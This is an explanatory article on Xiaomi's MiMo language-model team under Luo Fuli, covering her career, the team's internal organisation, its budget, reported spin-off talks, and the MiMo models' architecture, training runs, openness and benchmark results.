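# Xiaomi's MiMo large-model team and its leadership under Luo Fuli

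## Luo Fuli's move from DeepSeek to Xiaomi

MiMo is a family of large language models that the Chinese company Xiaomi has published since April 2025. Luo Fuli, a researcher who previously worked at the AI company DeepSeek, heads the team that builds them. Xiaomi makes phones, home appliances and, more recently, electric cars. Its voice assistant, XiaoAi, runs on all of these products, so the company has an obvious use for its own model.

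### The technology in brief

A large language model is a neural network trained on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) to predict the next token. It stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight, even if the developer doesn't publish the data or the training code.

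MiMo-V2-Flash, the model that Luo presented at her first Xiaomi event, is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a small router picks 8 of 256 parallel sub-networks, called "experts", to process each token, according to LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The model has 309 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion for any one token, whereas an ordinary model uses all its parameters every time. This lets it store a great deal while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller model.

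Reinforcement learning usually follows the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored (for example, by a program that checks the answer), and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Luo's career before Xiaomi

Luo comes from Yibin, in Sichuan province. She studied computer science at Beijing Normal University and then earned a master's degree in computational linguistics at Peking University. According to Longport, she had eight papers at ACL, the leading conference in that field, in 2019 while still a student, and was first author on two of them.

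Her first job was at Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy. According to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026), in *“AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力”*, she led the development there of VECO, a multilingual pre-trained language model, and pushed forward the open-source release of AliceMind, Alibaba's collection of pre-trained models. In 2022 she joined High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, to work on deep learning, and then moved to DeepSeek as a researcher.

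Her role at DeepSeek is less clear. Sources agree that she worked on DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model released in May 2024, but they describe her part differently. National Business Daily says she took part in its development, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard calls her one of its key developers, and Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025) calls her a "core developer". None of the three names a component she designed or a group she ran. Pandaily also credits her as a co-author of the DeepSeek paper that made the cover of *Nature*. An author credit on a large team's paper is good evidence that she took part and had some standing, but it doesn't show how much of the work was hers or that she managed anyone.

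The same caution applies to her citation count, which Pandaily puts at over 11,000, with about 8,000 from 2025. A paper's citations count in full for every co-author, and DeepSeek's work became famous in 2025, so much of her total probably reflects the company's reach.

The Chinese press calls her a "prodigy", a "genius girl" or, in the headline of the National Business Daily article, an "AI才女" (roughly, a gifted woman of AI). Eight papers at a top conference is an unusual record for a master's student, but these labels imply inborn talent, for which the outlets offer no evidence, and they have no bearing on whether she can run a large engineering team.

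Luo has rejected the "prodigy" label more than once. In a February 2025 post, which Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026) reproduces in Chinese and English, she wrote that she had denied being a prodigy years earlier, and that the higher people lift someone, the harder the fall. She also asked social media accounts to stop pestering her family, friends and former schoolteachers. She had earlier described the ACL papers as the result of nearly a year's work and perhaps some luck. "I'm not a genius," she repeats in Peking University's *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch* (2026), where she attributes her progress to curiosity, solid execution and some stubbornness. She complains there that such titles make success look innate and leave out the effort.

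### The reported offer and the announcement

The February post came amid a wave of public attention, much of it about money. According to National Business Daily, the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported in early 2025 that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had tried to hire Luo to lead a large-model team at a salary of about 10 million yuan a year. She was still considering whether to accept, according to the report. The story trended on Weibo, the Chinese social network.

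Pandaily dates the first such reports to late 2024 and gives the sum as "tens of millions", as does Ngo (2025) in *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*. The Standard gives 10 million and calls the story a rumour. The difference may be only a matter of translation, because the Chinese phrase 千万元 literally means ten million yuan, but writers also use it loosely for sums of that order. Ten million yuan is about 1.4 million US dollars at the exchange rate Ngo gives.

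Ngo points out that neither Xiaomi nor Luo confirmed the offer, so it remains a press report. The report concerns an approach by Lei and is not evidence of what Xiaomi pays her now.

Luo left DeepSeek in 2025. The only confirmation in the coverage comes from a relative cited by The Standard, which does not give a month. On 12 November 2025, Luo announced on social media that she was at Xiaomi MiMo, working with a group of researchers towards AI that moves from language into the physical world.

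She did not disclose when she had started, and the Chinese text of the post, as National Business Daily quotes it, did not give her a title. Pandaily and Ngo were already describing her as the team's leader on the first day of coverage, whereas KrASIA's *Former DeepSeek researcher joins Xiaomi* (2025) reported only that she had joined "to work on MiMo".

The ambiguity ended after five weeks, on 17 December, when she introduced MiMo-V2-Flash at Xiaomi's annual conference for business partners. TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025) describes her as head of the MiMo large-model team, as does later coverage.

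### Whether she led MiMo from the start

The MiMo project predates Luo, though profiles that introduce it through her can suggest otherwise. According to Tech Buzz China's *LUAN Jian (栾剑)* (2026), Xiaomi had a large-model team in its AI Lab from April 2023, led by Luan Jian, a speech specialist who had worked at Toshiba's research arm in China and then as chief speech scientist for Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. Luo joined and took over that work in late 2025, while Luan moved to algorithms for AI agents, according to Yang's *消息称小米小爱同学组织架构大调整* (2026), a short news item that relays reporting by the business outlet 36Kr.

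Xiaomi had released the first MiMo model, MiMo-7B, more than half a year earlier, on 30 April 2025. It is a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, and the team designed it for mathematics and programming from the beginning instead of adding those skills at the end. LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) describes training it on about 25 trillion tokens in three stages. In the second stage, the team raised the share of mathematics and code to about 70 per cent. In the third, it added worked answers generated by other reasoning models and quadrupled the length of text the model could handle at once, to 32,768 tokens.

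The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check by rule. If a solution to a hard programming problem earns a reward only by passing every test, a weak model almost never earns one and has nothing to learn from, so the team graded the tests by difficulty and gave partial credit. The finished model scored 55.4 on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, 4.7 points ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini.

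The specialisation is clear in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 32.9, against 5.0 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B. On C-Eval, a test of general knowledge in Chinese, it scored 68.7 against Qwen's 81.8. Xiaomi ran some of these comparisons itself, including LiveCodeBench, and the wide gap there may partly reflect the test conditions.

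MiMo-7B was also trained to predict several tokens ahead, an idea the team took from DeepSeek-V3. This is not evidence that Luo was involved, because DeepSeek had published the method and any laboratory could read it.

The contributor lists at the end of each MiMo report are better evidence. The team published three reports before Luo's announcement, one on MiMo-7B, one on a model that handles images and video (LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025)), and one on a speech model (LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025), which Xiaomi's site dates to 19 September 2025). The fourth row of the table covers the first report published after the announcement.

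| Report | Published | Luo Fuli | "Cici" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo* (MiMo-7B) | May 2025 | not listed | core contributor |
| *MiMo-VL Technical Report* | June 2025 | not listed | core contributor |
| *MiMo-Audio* | September 2025 | not listed | corresponding author |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | January 2026 | core contributor and corresponding author | not listed |

The speech report lists its corresponding author only as "Cici". A corresponding author answers for a paper to outside readers and is often a senior member of the group, but no reliable source identifies Cici, so the credit is not evidence for or against anyone's leadership.

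Luo is missing from the first three lists, so she had no public credit for the early models. Her absence does not establish that she had no role in them, because Luan, who ran the large-model team at the time according to 36Kr, is missing from the same lists, and the team also thanks contributors it does not name. The chronology in Yang is stronger evidence that Luo did not lead the work from the start, and Tech Buzz China had reported the same succession a month earlier.

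Sixteen of the 21 core contributors listed for MiMo-7B are also among the 57 listed for MiMo-V2-Flash. The team Luo took over therefore included people who had already built a model together.

### The October paper

Luo was working with MiMo researchers before she announced where she worked. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), posted on 14 October 2025, addresses a training problem in mixture-of-experts models. Luo is the last of its seven authors. Five of her six co-authors appear in the MiMo-7B contributor list, four of them as core contributors. Xiaomi put the paper on its MiMo site a week after it was posted, three weeks before Luo's public announcement.

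The problem is specific to the kind of model the team was then building. In reinforcement learning, one program, the inference engine, generates the model's attempts at a task, and another computes the updates to the model. The router should choose the same experts in both programs. Ma and colleagues found that it often does not, and that its choices can differ even when the same computation runs twice under identical conditions. Training then adjusts experts that had no part in producing the answer, and in bad cases the run collapses. Their fix records the router's choices during generation and replays them during the update. In their experiments, this prevented collapse and outperformed two existing remedies without slowing training.

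The team later trained MiMo-V2-Flash using the method from the paper Luo signed in October, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. She presented the model on stage in December.

Luo's formal position in October is unclear. Pandaily and Ngo both report that the paper listed her as an "independent researcher", and Pandaily adds that this was widely seen as a transition under a non-compete agreement, which bars someone from joining a competitor for a time. Xiaomi's listing of Ma and colleagues gives names without affiliations. The non-compete explanation is plausible, but neither outlet cites a contract or a statement from Luo, so it remains unconfirmed, like the salary.

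Wallstreetcn's *Luo Fuli's first Xiaomi achievement! Open-source embodied large model* (2025) presented MiMo-Embodied, a model for robots and self-driving cars, as her first paper, released less than ten days after she officially joined. It was at least her second with MiMo researchers, after the October paper. Training a model, testing it on 29 benchmarks and writing it up takes more than ten days, so either she had been working with the team for some time before 12 November, or she put her name to research that was nearly finished when she arrived.

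It is also unclear how much of the larger MiMo-V2-Flash project Luo directed, because neither she nor Xiaomi has said when she started. The model has 309 billion parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens of text before reinforcement learning began. Luo presented it 35 days after her announcement, so much of the work must have been under way before the public knew she was at Xiaomi.

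## Who directs MiMo inside Xiaomi

Luo directs the research behind MiMo's base models. Xiaomi's product units decide how its phones, cars and speakers use those models, and founder Lei Jun has announced the AI budget himself. Press reports tend not to distinguish these roles. The Standard, for example, calls Luo "Xiaomi's AI lead". Her research role is the best documented of the three, while much of the information about the other two comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Chinese business press.

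### The research team

Luo's team has just over a hundred people, including 20 to 30 core researchers, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *小米大模型业务被传分拆独立，雷军和罗福莉有分歧？*. Guancha does not define "core researcher". The MiMo-V2-Flash report lists 57 core contributors, probably because it credits people for work on that one model, regardless of seniority. Xiaomi had 23,185 research and development staff at the end of September 2026, according to Yang Jingli (2026), in *小米Q3财报出炉*, so roughly one in 200 of them works for Luo. No deputy or group head stands out in the coverage, and the contributor lists in the MiMo papers do not identify one.

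The best evidence that Luo sets the research agenda is that she explains it in public. According to National Business Daily, she wrote on 17 September 2026 that the team had spent almost half a year studying how far reinforcement learning could go, and was scaling up computing power, the range of training tasks, and the evaluation of the model's attempts. A week later she announced a new architecture for the next generation, MiMo-V3, built around a technique for processing long texts more efficiently, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi's MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026). These announcements don't show who had the ideas or who at Xiaomi could overrule her, but together with her credit as corresponding author on MiMo-V2-Flash, they make it unlikely that she is a figurehead.

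It is unclear who manages Luo, because none of the reports about her promotion, the July reorganisation or the possible spin-off names a superior. In 2023 her predecessor, Luan Jian, reported to Wang Bin, director of Xiaomi's AI Lab and vice-chair of its technical committee, according to *MiMo 基座大模型，小米最有远见的一次投入* by the technology site Leiphone (雷锋网, 2026). Luo took over Luan's work, but she may not report to the same person.

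### The reorganisation of XiaoAi

XiaoAi brings MiMo to more people than any other product. The assistant had 175.9 million monthly users in September 2026, according to Yang Jingli's account of Xiaomi's results. On 7 July 2026, 36Kr reported, citing several people with knowledge of the matter, that Xiaomi was dividing the work on XiaoAi among several teams. Other outlets repeated the report within hours. Guancha's *小米调整AI产品组织架构* (2026) is the fullest retelling.

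Before the change, a team under Wang Gang was responsible for the XiaoAi assistant. Wang had built its technical architecture from scratch, starting in 2016. His team worked mainly on conversation, voice and content, which ran on remote servers. This suits speakers and televisions, which have little computing power of their own. An assistant in a car or phone must also respond quickly and dependably, detect what is happening around the device, and have deep control over its functions.

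The new arrangement splits the assistant into layers:

- Luo's team supplies the base model, which interprets a request and works out what to do about it.
- Luan Jian's team does the cloud engineering around the model. It builds what engineers call a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and data and gives other programs a reliable way to call it.
- The operating-system teams in the phone, car and other product units build the part that runs on the device. This work previously belonged to the XiaoAi product team.

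Wang moved to the robotics business after nearly ten years on XiaoAi, according to TechWeb's *消息称小米调整小爱同学组织架构* (2026). Luan's job is now to make his successor's model usable in products.

According to Yang's July news item, one of 36Kr's sources said the purpose was to rebuild the company's technical architecture on the pattern of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. Xiaomi already had its own agent, miclaw, which runs on MiMo and entered a small closed test in March. The company's president, Lu Weibing, later said miclaw would power XiaoAi.

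According to Guancha, 36Kr's sources named the phone and car businesses as the main force behind the reorganisation. The car business had a particular reason to want it, because ByteDance's cloud arm and Alibaba were both offering carmakers assistants based on their own models, and Xiaomi risked having an outside supplier provide the assistant in its cars.

A person with knowledge of the matter told Leiphone that the phone, car, home-device and XiaoAi teams could still choose a model for each function based on quality, cost and readiness. If that is right, Luo's team has to compete for users inside Xiaomi much as an outside supplier would. Xiaomi declined to comment on the reorganisation, so this account of the division of labour relies on sources who spoke to 36Kr and Leiphone.

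Xiaomi's products have made more use of MiMo since then. According to Yang Jingli, Lu said on the 24 November results call that the version of XiaoAi in HyperOS 4, the operating system Xiaomi released in August, uses MiMo to organise tasks and generate content. The recent Xiaomi 18 Fold phone also runs a MiMo model on the device. Neither example shows that the product units can no longer choose another model.

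### Models outside Luo's remit

A separate team under Kong Tao, who previously led robotics at ByteDance, develops models for Xiaomi's robots. Kong joined Xiaomi in 2025 and brought several former colleagues with him, according to TechNode, citing the Chinese site IT Home. His team operates separately within the robotics division, which has about 200 employees. Xiaomi has already released a foundation model for robots, Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Wang Gang now works in robotics too, but the reports do not explain how his job relates to Kong's.

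A model with "MiMo" in its name does not necessarily come from Luo's team. MiMo-VL-Miloco, for example, comes from a different Xiaomi group. Miloco is Xiaomi's smart-home project, which the company unveiled in November 2025, the month Luo announced her arrival, according to TMTPost's *Xiaomi Unveils Fast, Low-Cost AI Model*.

### The AI budget

In March 2026 Lei said that Xiaomi would invest at least 60 billion yuan in AI over the following three years. Caixin's *Xiaomi Unveils Trio of Large AI Models in $8.7 Billion Bet* (2026), published on 21 March, gives the same sum in dollars in its headline. Lei promised more than 16 billion yuan for 2026 alone, covering both research and capital spending, according to Peng's *Xiaomi joins global AI agent race with lower-priced models*. If 2026 is the first of the three years and Xiaomi spends close to that figure, it would need to spend about 22 billion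 yuan in each of the next two to meet the pledge.

Both figures cover AI across the whole group, and Luo's share is not public. The few costs the team has published are far smaller. For example, one reinforcement-learning run for the MiMo-V2.6 models cost about $3.5 million, excluding the months of experiments before the run, the first phase of training, and serving the models to customers.

Actual spending is also hard to compare with the promised 16 billion yuan, which includes capital spending that research expenses largely leave out. Xiaomi spent 27.4 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, and AI accounted for more than 30 per cent of it, according to Yang Jingli. That is at least 8.2 billion yuan, or about half the promised sum.

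The businesses that pay for this work are having a bad year. Net profit fell 68 per cent to 3.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi's Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026). Phone shipments fell 29 per cent to 30.7 million, but a 40 per cent rise in the average price kept phone revenue almost level. The division that includes cars and AI made an operating loss of 3.4 billion yuan, up from 2.6 billion in the second quarter.

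Research spending already shows some strain, with year-on-year growth slowing from 18.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 2 per cent in the third. In December 2025 Lu expected the group to spend around 40 billion yuan on research and development in 2026, TMTPost reports. To reach that figure, Xiaomi would have to spend about 12.6 billion in the last quarter, after 9.2 billion in each of the previous two. Still, it held about 219 billion yuan in cash reserves at the end of June, according to Guancha, so it can afford the AI pledge if Lei continues to give it priority.

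Xiaomi's decision to build its own base model is open to debate. Leiphone describes a long-standing view in the phone industry that phone makers don't need one, because training, computing and salaries are permanent costs, hardware profits are thin, and a company can license a model and concentrate on the features around it.

Leiphone argues for paying anyway because agents could threaten part of phone makers' profit. That part comes from app stores, pre-installed software, browsers and advertising, which all depend on people opening apps. If people instead ask an agent to book a taxi or order the shopping, whoever runs the agent chooses which service gets the business. A phone maker without its own agent would be left making the hardware for another company's agent. Xiaomi previously had a similar dispute with Huami, an important partner in its fitness bands and watches, over who owned the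 users' health data.

The argument depends on agents displacing apps, which is still a forecast. Under it, Luo's team would also face an easier test than the public rankings, because MiMo would only have to be good enough for Xiaomi's own devices. But the argument gives Lei a strong reason to keep control of the model.

### Luo's promotion to level 22

Xiaomi promoted Luo to level 22, its highest staff grade, on a list issued internally on 22 September 2026. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported the promotion, and TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026) and other sites relayed it. *消息称小米大模型负责人罗福莉晋升至22级，已是小米职级体系最高级别* (JRJ, 金融界, 2026) reports that the list also included several heads of other businesses, so Luo's promotion was not necessarily a reward for MiMo-V2.6, which Xiaomi released the same day.

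A grade measures seniority and is separate from a post. A person close to Xiaomi said that beyond level 22, employees advance mainly by changing jobs. The reports mention no new title for Luo, no additional teams and no authority over the AI budget. The promotion is good evidence that Xiaomi values her highly, but it doesn't show that her responsibilities have grown.

### The spin-off reports

On 18 November 2026, 36Kr and another outlet, TOP华人科创社, reported that Xiaomi might turn MiMo into a separate company with outside funding, and that several investment firms had already made preliminary contact. They also reported that Lei and Luo still disagreed about the idea, and that Luo had spoken to a few investors and financing advisers and might leave to start her own company.

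Guancha summarised the claims on 20 November and asked Xiaomi about them, but had received no reply when it published. Xiaomi had announced no such plan. Guancha attributes the claims to the two outlets and cites no source of its own, so its article does not corroborate them. It also does not explain what the disagreement is about. Luo could want independence while Lei wants to keep MiMo, but they could equally be arguing over timing, price or how much of the company the researchers would own.

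Xiaomi would have plausible reasons to spin off MiMo. Guancha says outside shareholders would share the cost of training and computing, leaving Xiaomi more money for cars and phones. A separate company could also set aside shares for its core researchers, who would then profit directly if MiMo grew. At present, outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue MiMo earns, because Xiaomi reports it within a category that also includes car servicing. That category took in 1.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

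Lei would not necessarily lose control by accepting outside investment, as a recent deal by the short-video company Kuaishou shows. On 30 October Kuaishou announced that investors had put about 19.8 billion yuan into Beijing Kling, the subsidiary behind its video-generation model, Kling. The deal was a capital increase, so the subsidiary issued new shares and received the money itself. Such a deal reduces the parent's percentage stake even if the parent sells none of its existing shares.

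If Beijing Kling hands out all the shares it has reserved for staff, Kuaishou will keep 66.68 per cent of the equity, and so of the business's value, and 52.45 per cent of the votes. That is enough to win any decision that needs a simple majority. The other holders have more votes relative to their equity than Kuaishou does, so a parent that wants to keep control has to negotiate over votes as well as price.

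A similar deal would let Xiaomi share MiMo's costs and still direct the company. It would not help if Luo left to start her own, because Xiaomi would keep the existing models but lose the person who directs the research.

At an APEC business summit on 17 November, the day before the reports appeared, Lei presented MiMo as a way to give Xiaomi's customers a better experience. On the results call a week later, Lu described it as gradually becoming part of the phone, car and home businesses. Neither Yang Jingli's account of the results nor Yicai Global's mentions a spin-off. Both executives described MiMo as a component of Xiaomi's products, but a subsidiary with outside shareholders could also provide that component, so their remarks neither confirm nor rule out a deal.

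## What the team has built and how much of it is open

A spin-off would change who owns MiMo's next models, but Xiaomi could not take back the ones people have already downloaded. The company and the press call most of these releases "open-source", a loose term because a developer can release some parts of a model and keep others private.

### What "open" can mean

If a model's weights are open, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, train it further and keep using it even if the developer later regrets releasing them. A paid online service, however cheap, offers none of this, because the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time.

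Xiaomi publishes the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model or build a business on it without paying Xiaomi. Some other developers publish weights but restrict commercial use.

Other laboratories can reuse a published method without using the model itself. To rebuild the model or check what it learned from, they would also need the training code and data. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, for example, explains the architecture in enough detail to copy, but lists only the types of text used in training, such as web pages, books, academic papers and code. Outsiders therefore can't search that text for a copyrighted novel or a leaked exam question.

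The main releases since December 2025 compare as follows:

| Model | Released | Weights | Licence | Method | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Flash | December 2025 | yes | MIT | full report | code for running it |
| V2-Pro | March 2026 | no | none (paid access) | outline | none |
| V2.5 and V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | yes | MIT | architecture | code for running it |
| V2.6-Pro and V2.6-Flash | September 2026 | yes | MIT | full report | training curves, more promised |

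The V2-Flash report, on which Luo is a corresponding author, gives the team's reason for publishing the weights: to foster open research and collaboration.

### How MiMo-V2-Flash works

V2-Flash is the best documented of these models, and its successors reuse its main ideas. The team wanted a model that could handle long texts with little computation, because an agent has to keep track of everything it has read and done during a task.

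A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. Each layer keeps a key-value cache, which stores some numbers for every earlier token the layer may need. A global-attention layer can use the whole text, so its cache grows with every new token. A sliding-window layer can use only the last 128 tokens, so its cache stops growing at that length.

V2-Flash has 48 layers, arranged in groups of five sliding-window layers followed by one global layer. The only exception is the first layer, which uses global attention to stabilise training. That makes 39 sliding-window layers and 9 global ones.

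The saving on a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest the model accepts, follows from these numbers:

- With global attention everywhere, the model would store 48 × 262,144 entries, or about 12.6 million.
- With the actual layout, it stores 9 × 262,144 + 39 × 128 entries, or about 2.4 million.

The cache is therefore about 5.3 times smaller, shrinking from roughly 32 gigabytes to 6 at two bytes per number. Entries in the sliding-window layers are twice as large as those in the global layers, but there are so few of them that the ratio barely changes. The team reports a saving of "nearly 6×", which is what a five-to-one pattern would yield without the extra global layer. The saving is smaller on shorter texts, at about 4.2 times for 4,096 tokens.

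The team used a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, to test whether such a narrow window makes a model miss connections across a long text. On MRCR, a test of finding items in long conversations, the version with a 128-token window scored 34.4, against 32.5 for global attention in every layer. A wider window of 512 tokens scored only 19.6. The team guesses that a very narrow window forces a clean division of labour, in which the global layers handle everything distant. It describes its exploration of the design as preliminary.

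The narrow window worked only when the team added a learned term called an attention sink. Attention weights normally have to add up to 1, so the model must attend to something even when nothing in the window is useful. The sink lets the weights add up to less. The small model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 57.3 to 54.9 without the sink and rose to 58.3 with it.

Multi-token prediction makes the model generate text faster. Small add-on blocks, with 0.33 billion parameters each, predict the next few tokens, and the main model then checks all the predictions at once. This takes less time than producing the tokens one by one, as long as most predictions are right. With three blocks, the model produces up to 3.6 tokens per check and runs up to 2.6 times as fast. The gain is largest on predictable text such as web code.

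### Combining several teachers

The team also had to deal with a common problem in the last phase of training, where improving one skill often damages another. Its answer, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, has three steps:

1. The team trains the model on millions of example answers.
2. It makes several specialist versions, mostly through reinforcement learning, for areas such as mathematics, coding and web search. These are the teachers.
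3. A single student model writes its own answers, and the teacher for that area grades every token.

The grade is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.4, the grade is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the grade is about −0.69. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer, so grading every token gives the student much more to learn from. The team can also add a score for the final result.

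The student matched its best teacher on most tests. Its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, where the best teacher scored 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, its score rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below its teacher's 74.2. The method was less successful on BrowseComp, a web-search test, where the student scored 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7. The student's creative writing score also fell by almost four points.

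By the team's own measurements, the finished model matched or slightly beat much larger open-weight models at fixing software, but it did worse at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, the base model scored 20.6, against 35.3 for the base version of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with more than three times as many parameters.

### Hunter Alpha and MiMo-V2-Pro

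On 11 March 2026, a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It was free and had no named developer or documentation. According to the blog Build Fast with AI, developers widely took it for DeepSeek's expected V4, and it processed more than 1 trillion tokens within a week. On 18 March, Luo revealed that it was an early internal test version of MiMo-V2-Pro.

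V2-Pro has more than 1 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Xiaomi's release note. The company sold access at what it said was a fifth of the price of Anthropic's comparable models, but did not publish the weights. Hunter Alpha had been free to use, but nobody outside Xiaomi could download or adapt it.

Luo wrote at the launch that the team would open-source the models once they were stable enough. That is a fair reason to wait, because a developer can fix a model on its own servers but can't recall a flawed one that other people have downloaded. The delay also made Xiaomi the only seller of the models for some weeks.

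V2.5 and V2.5-Pro followed on 28 April, both under the MIT licence, according to MobileMasr's *Xiaomi Launches MiMo-V2.5* (2026). V2.5-Pro, the larger model, has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Its model card, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, describes the same attention layout and multi-token prediction as V2-Flash. Xiaomi almost certainly developed it from V2-Pro. V2-Pro itself has no collection on Xiaomi's page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so Luo kept her promise through its successor.

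### The live-streamed training run

According to Xinzhiyuan (新智元, 2026), in *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7*, V2.6 has the same base model and parameter count as V2.5, so its improvement comes from the later training. The team showed the reinforcement learning live on a public web page.

At each step of the run, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each. Training then reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for their task and discouraged the rest. Comparing 16 attempts at the same task shows which of the model's approaches work better, which a single attempt can't show.

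That makes 1,568 × 16 = 25,088 trajectories per step, and 752,640 over 30 steps. Each model's run produced that many, for a total of about 1.5 million. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026), citing Xiaomi's technical report, gives an average trajectory length of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. The tasks were multi-step, and coding tasks made up 68 per cent of the mix.

| | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
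| Reported cost of the run | $0.85 million | $2.62 million |
| Cost per trajectory | $1.13 | $3.48 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 before | 48.8 | 58.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 after | 65.68 | 72.57 |

On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software-engineering tasks that the team did not use in training, Flash gained about 17 points and Pro about 14. Flash's final score was well above the larger Pro model's starting score. This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than the training tasks, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because both the training and the test were mainly about software.

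Updating the model took 43.5 per cent of Pro's budget, generating the attempts 43.8 per cent, and grading them 12.7 per cent, or about $330,000. Grading was expensive because the team used an AI agent to compare all 16 attempts at a complicated task. The agent judged whether each solution passed the tests and was precise and easy to maintain. Xinzhiyuan reports that the model tended to write bloated code without this grader.

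Two engineering choices kept the run going. Some tasks took minutes and others hours, so the team scored and learned from each attempt as soon as it finished, which kept the faster processors from sitting idle. The team also froze the router so that its choice of experts wouldn't drift during training. The October 2025 paper that Luo co-authored had addressed a related instability by replaying the router's choices.

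The published costs cover only the final runs. A lab starting from scratch would also pay for a base model, months of experiments and researchers' salaries, so it would spend far more than $3.5 million.

Luo wrote in an essay on X that the run was very likely the largest single reinforcement-learning run in the open-source world, and that its research and engineering challenges exceeded those of DeepSeek's R1. The claim about size is hard to check because few laboratories publish comparable figures, and it doesn't cover closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

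### What others can reuse from V2.6

Luo promised on 17 September that the team would open-source the details over the following weeks, according to IT Home (IT之家, 2026), in *小米直播训练MiMo-V2.6模型，罗福莉称沉寂半年钻研一件事*. By the time of the release, the team had published:

- the weights of both models after reinforcement learning
- a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, which the team made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate V2.6
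- a technical report covering the mix of tasks, the grading and the costs
- the training curves and running costs from the live page.

Xinzhiyuan describes the whole V2.6 series, including a third product called Pro UltraSpeed, as fully open-source. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face has no separate weights for UltraSpeed. It seems to be the Pro model served faster at a higher price, so outsiders are probably missing only the speed.

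Franzen sees V2.6 as part of an effort to build a complete set of open tools for agents, including training environments and infrastructure. The live curves are already unusual, and AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the page one of the coolest public resources on large-scale reinforcement learning. Other teams can compare their own runs with the curves and see how quickly a model of this size improves. To repeat the run, they would also need the tasks and the software that graded them.

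Another advantage of publishing results live is that a team can't quietly drop a failed run. That protection was only partial here, because the team already knew how the early steps had gone when Luo shared the link. By then the run had cost more than $1.25 million, over a third of the eventual total for both models.

Few people can run the Pro model themselves, because even in compressed form it would take up roughly half a terabyte and need a server with several high-end processors. Hugging Face lists 524 billion parameters for the download, about half the model's real number, probably because the file packs two compressed parameters into each byte. For most users, open weights mean that they can choose which company to rent the model from. The 9-billion-parameter version can run on a good personal computer.

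### Where V2.6-Pro stands now

V2.6-Pro scored 46 in September on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of tests it runs itself. The firm's *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page ranked the model first among 114 large open-weight models. Its score matched that of the proprietary Grok 4.7 and was seven points below that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. According to Xinzhiyuan, V2.6-Pro cost $0.13 per task to run, compared with $3.74 for Grok 4.7.

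On 20 November the model scored 30 and ranked fifth among open-weight models, according to Guancha. This score and the September score of 46 come from different versions of the index. The September score is from version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced with version 5 on 27 October. Guancha doesn't name a version, but the score of 46 it reports for the leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matches the version 5 results. New or revised tests make up 65 per cent of version 5, so the model's drop from 46 to 30 does not mean that it got worse.

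It does suggest that the new tests suit MiMo poorly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52.8 on the old version and 57 on the new one, so its lead over V2.6-Pro grew from about 7 points to 27, though the two scores may reflect different settings. One possible reason is that 60 per cent of version 5 uses private questions or answers, which are much harder for developers to train for, even by accident. Another is that the new tests include skills that MiMo's training covered less well, such as scientific research by an agent.

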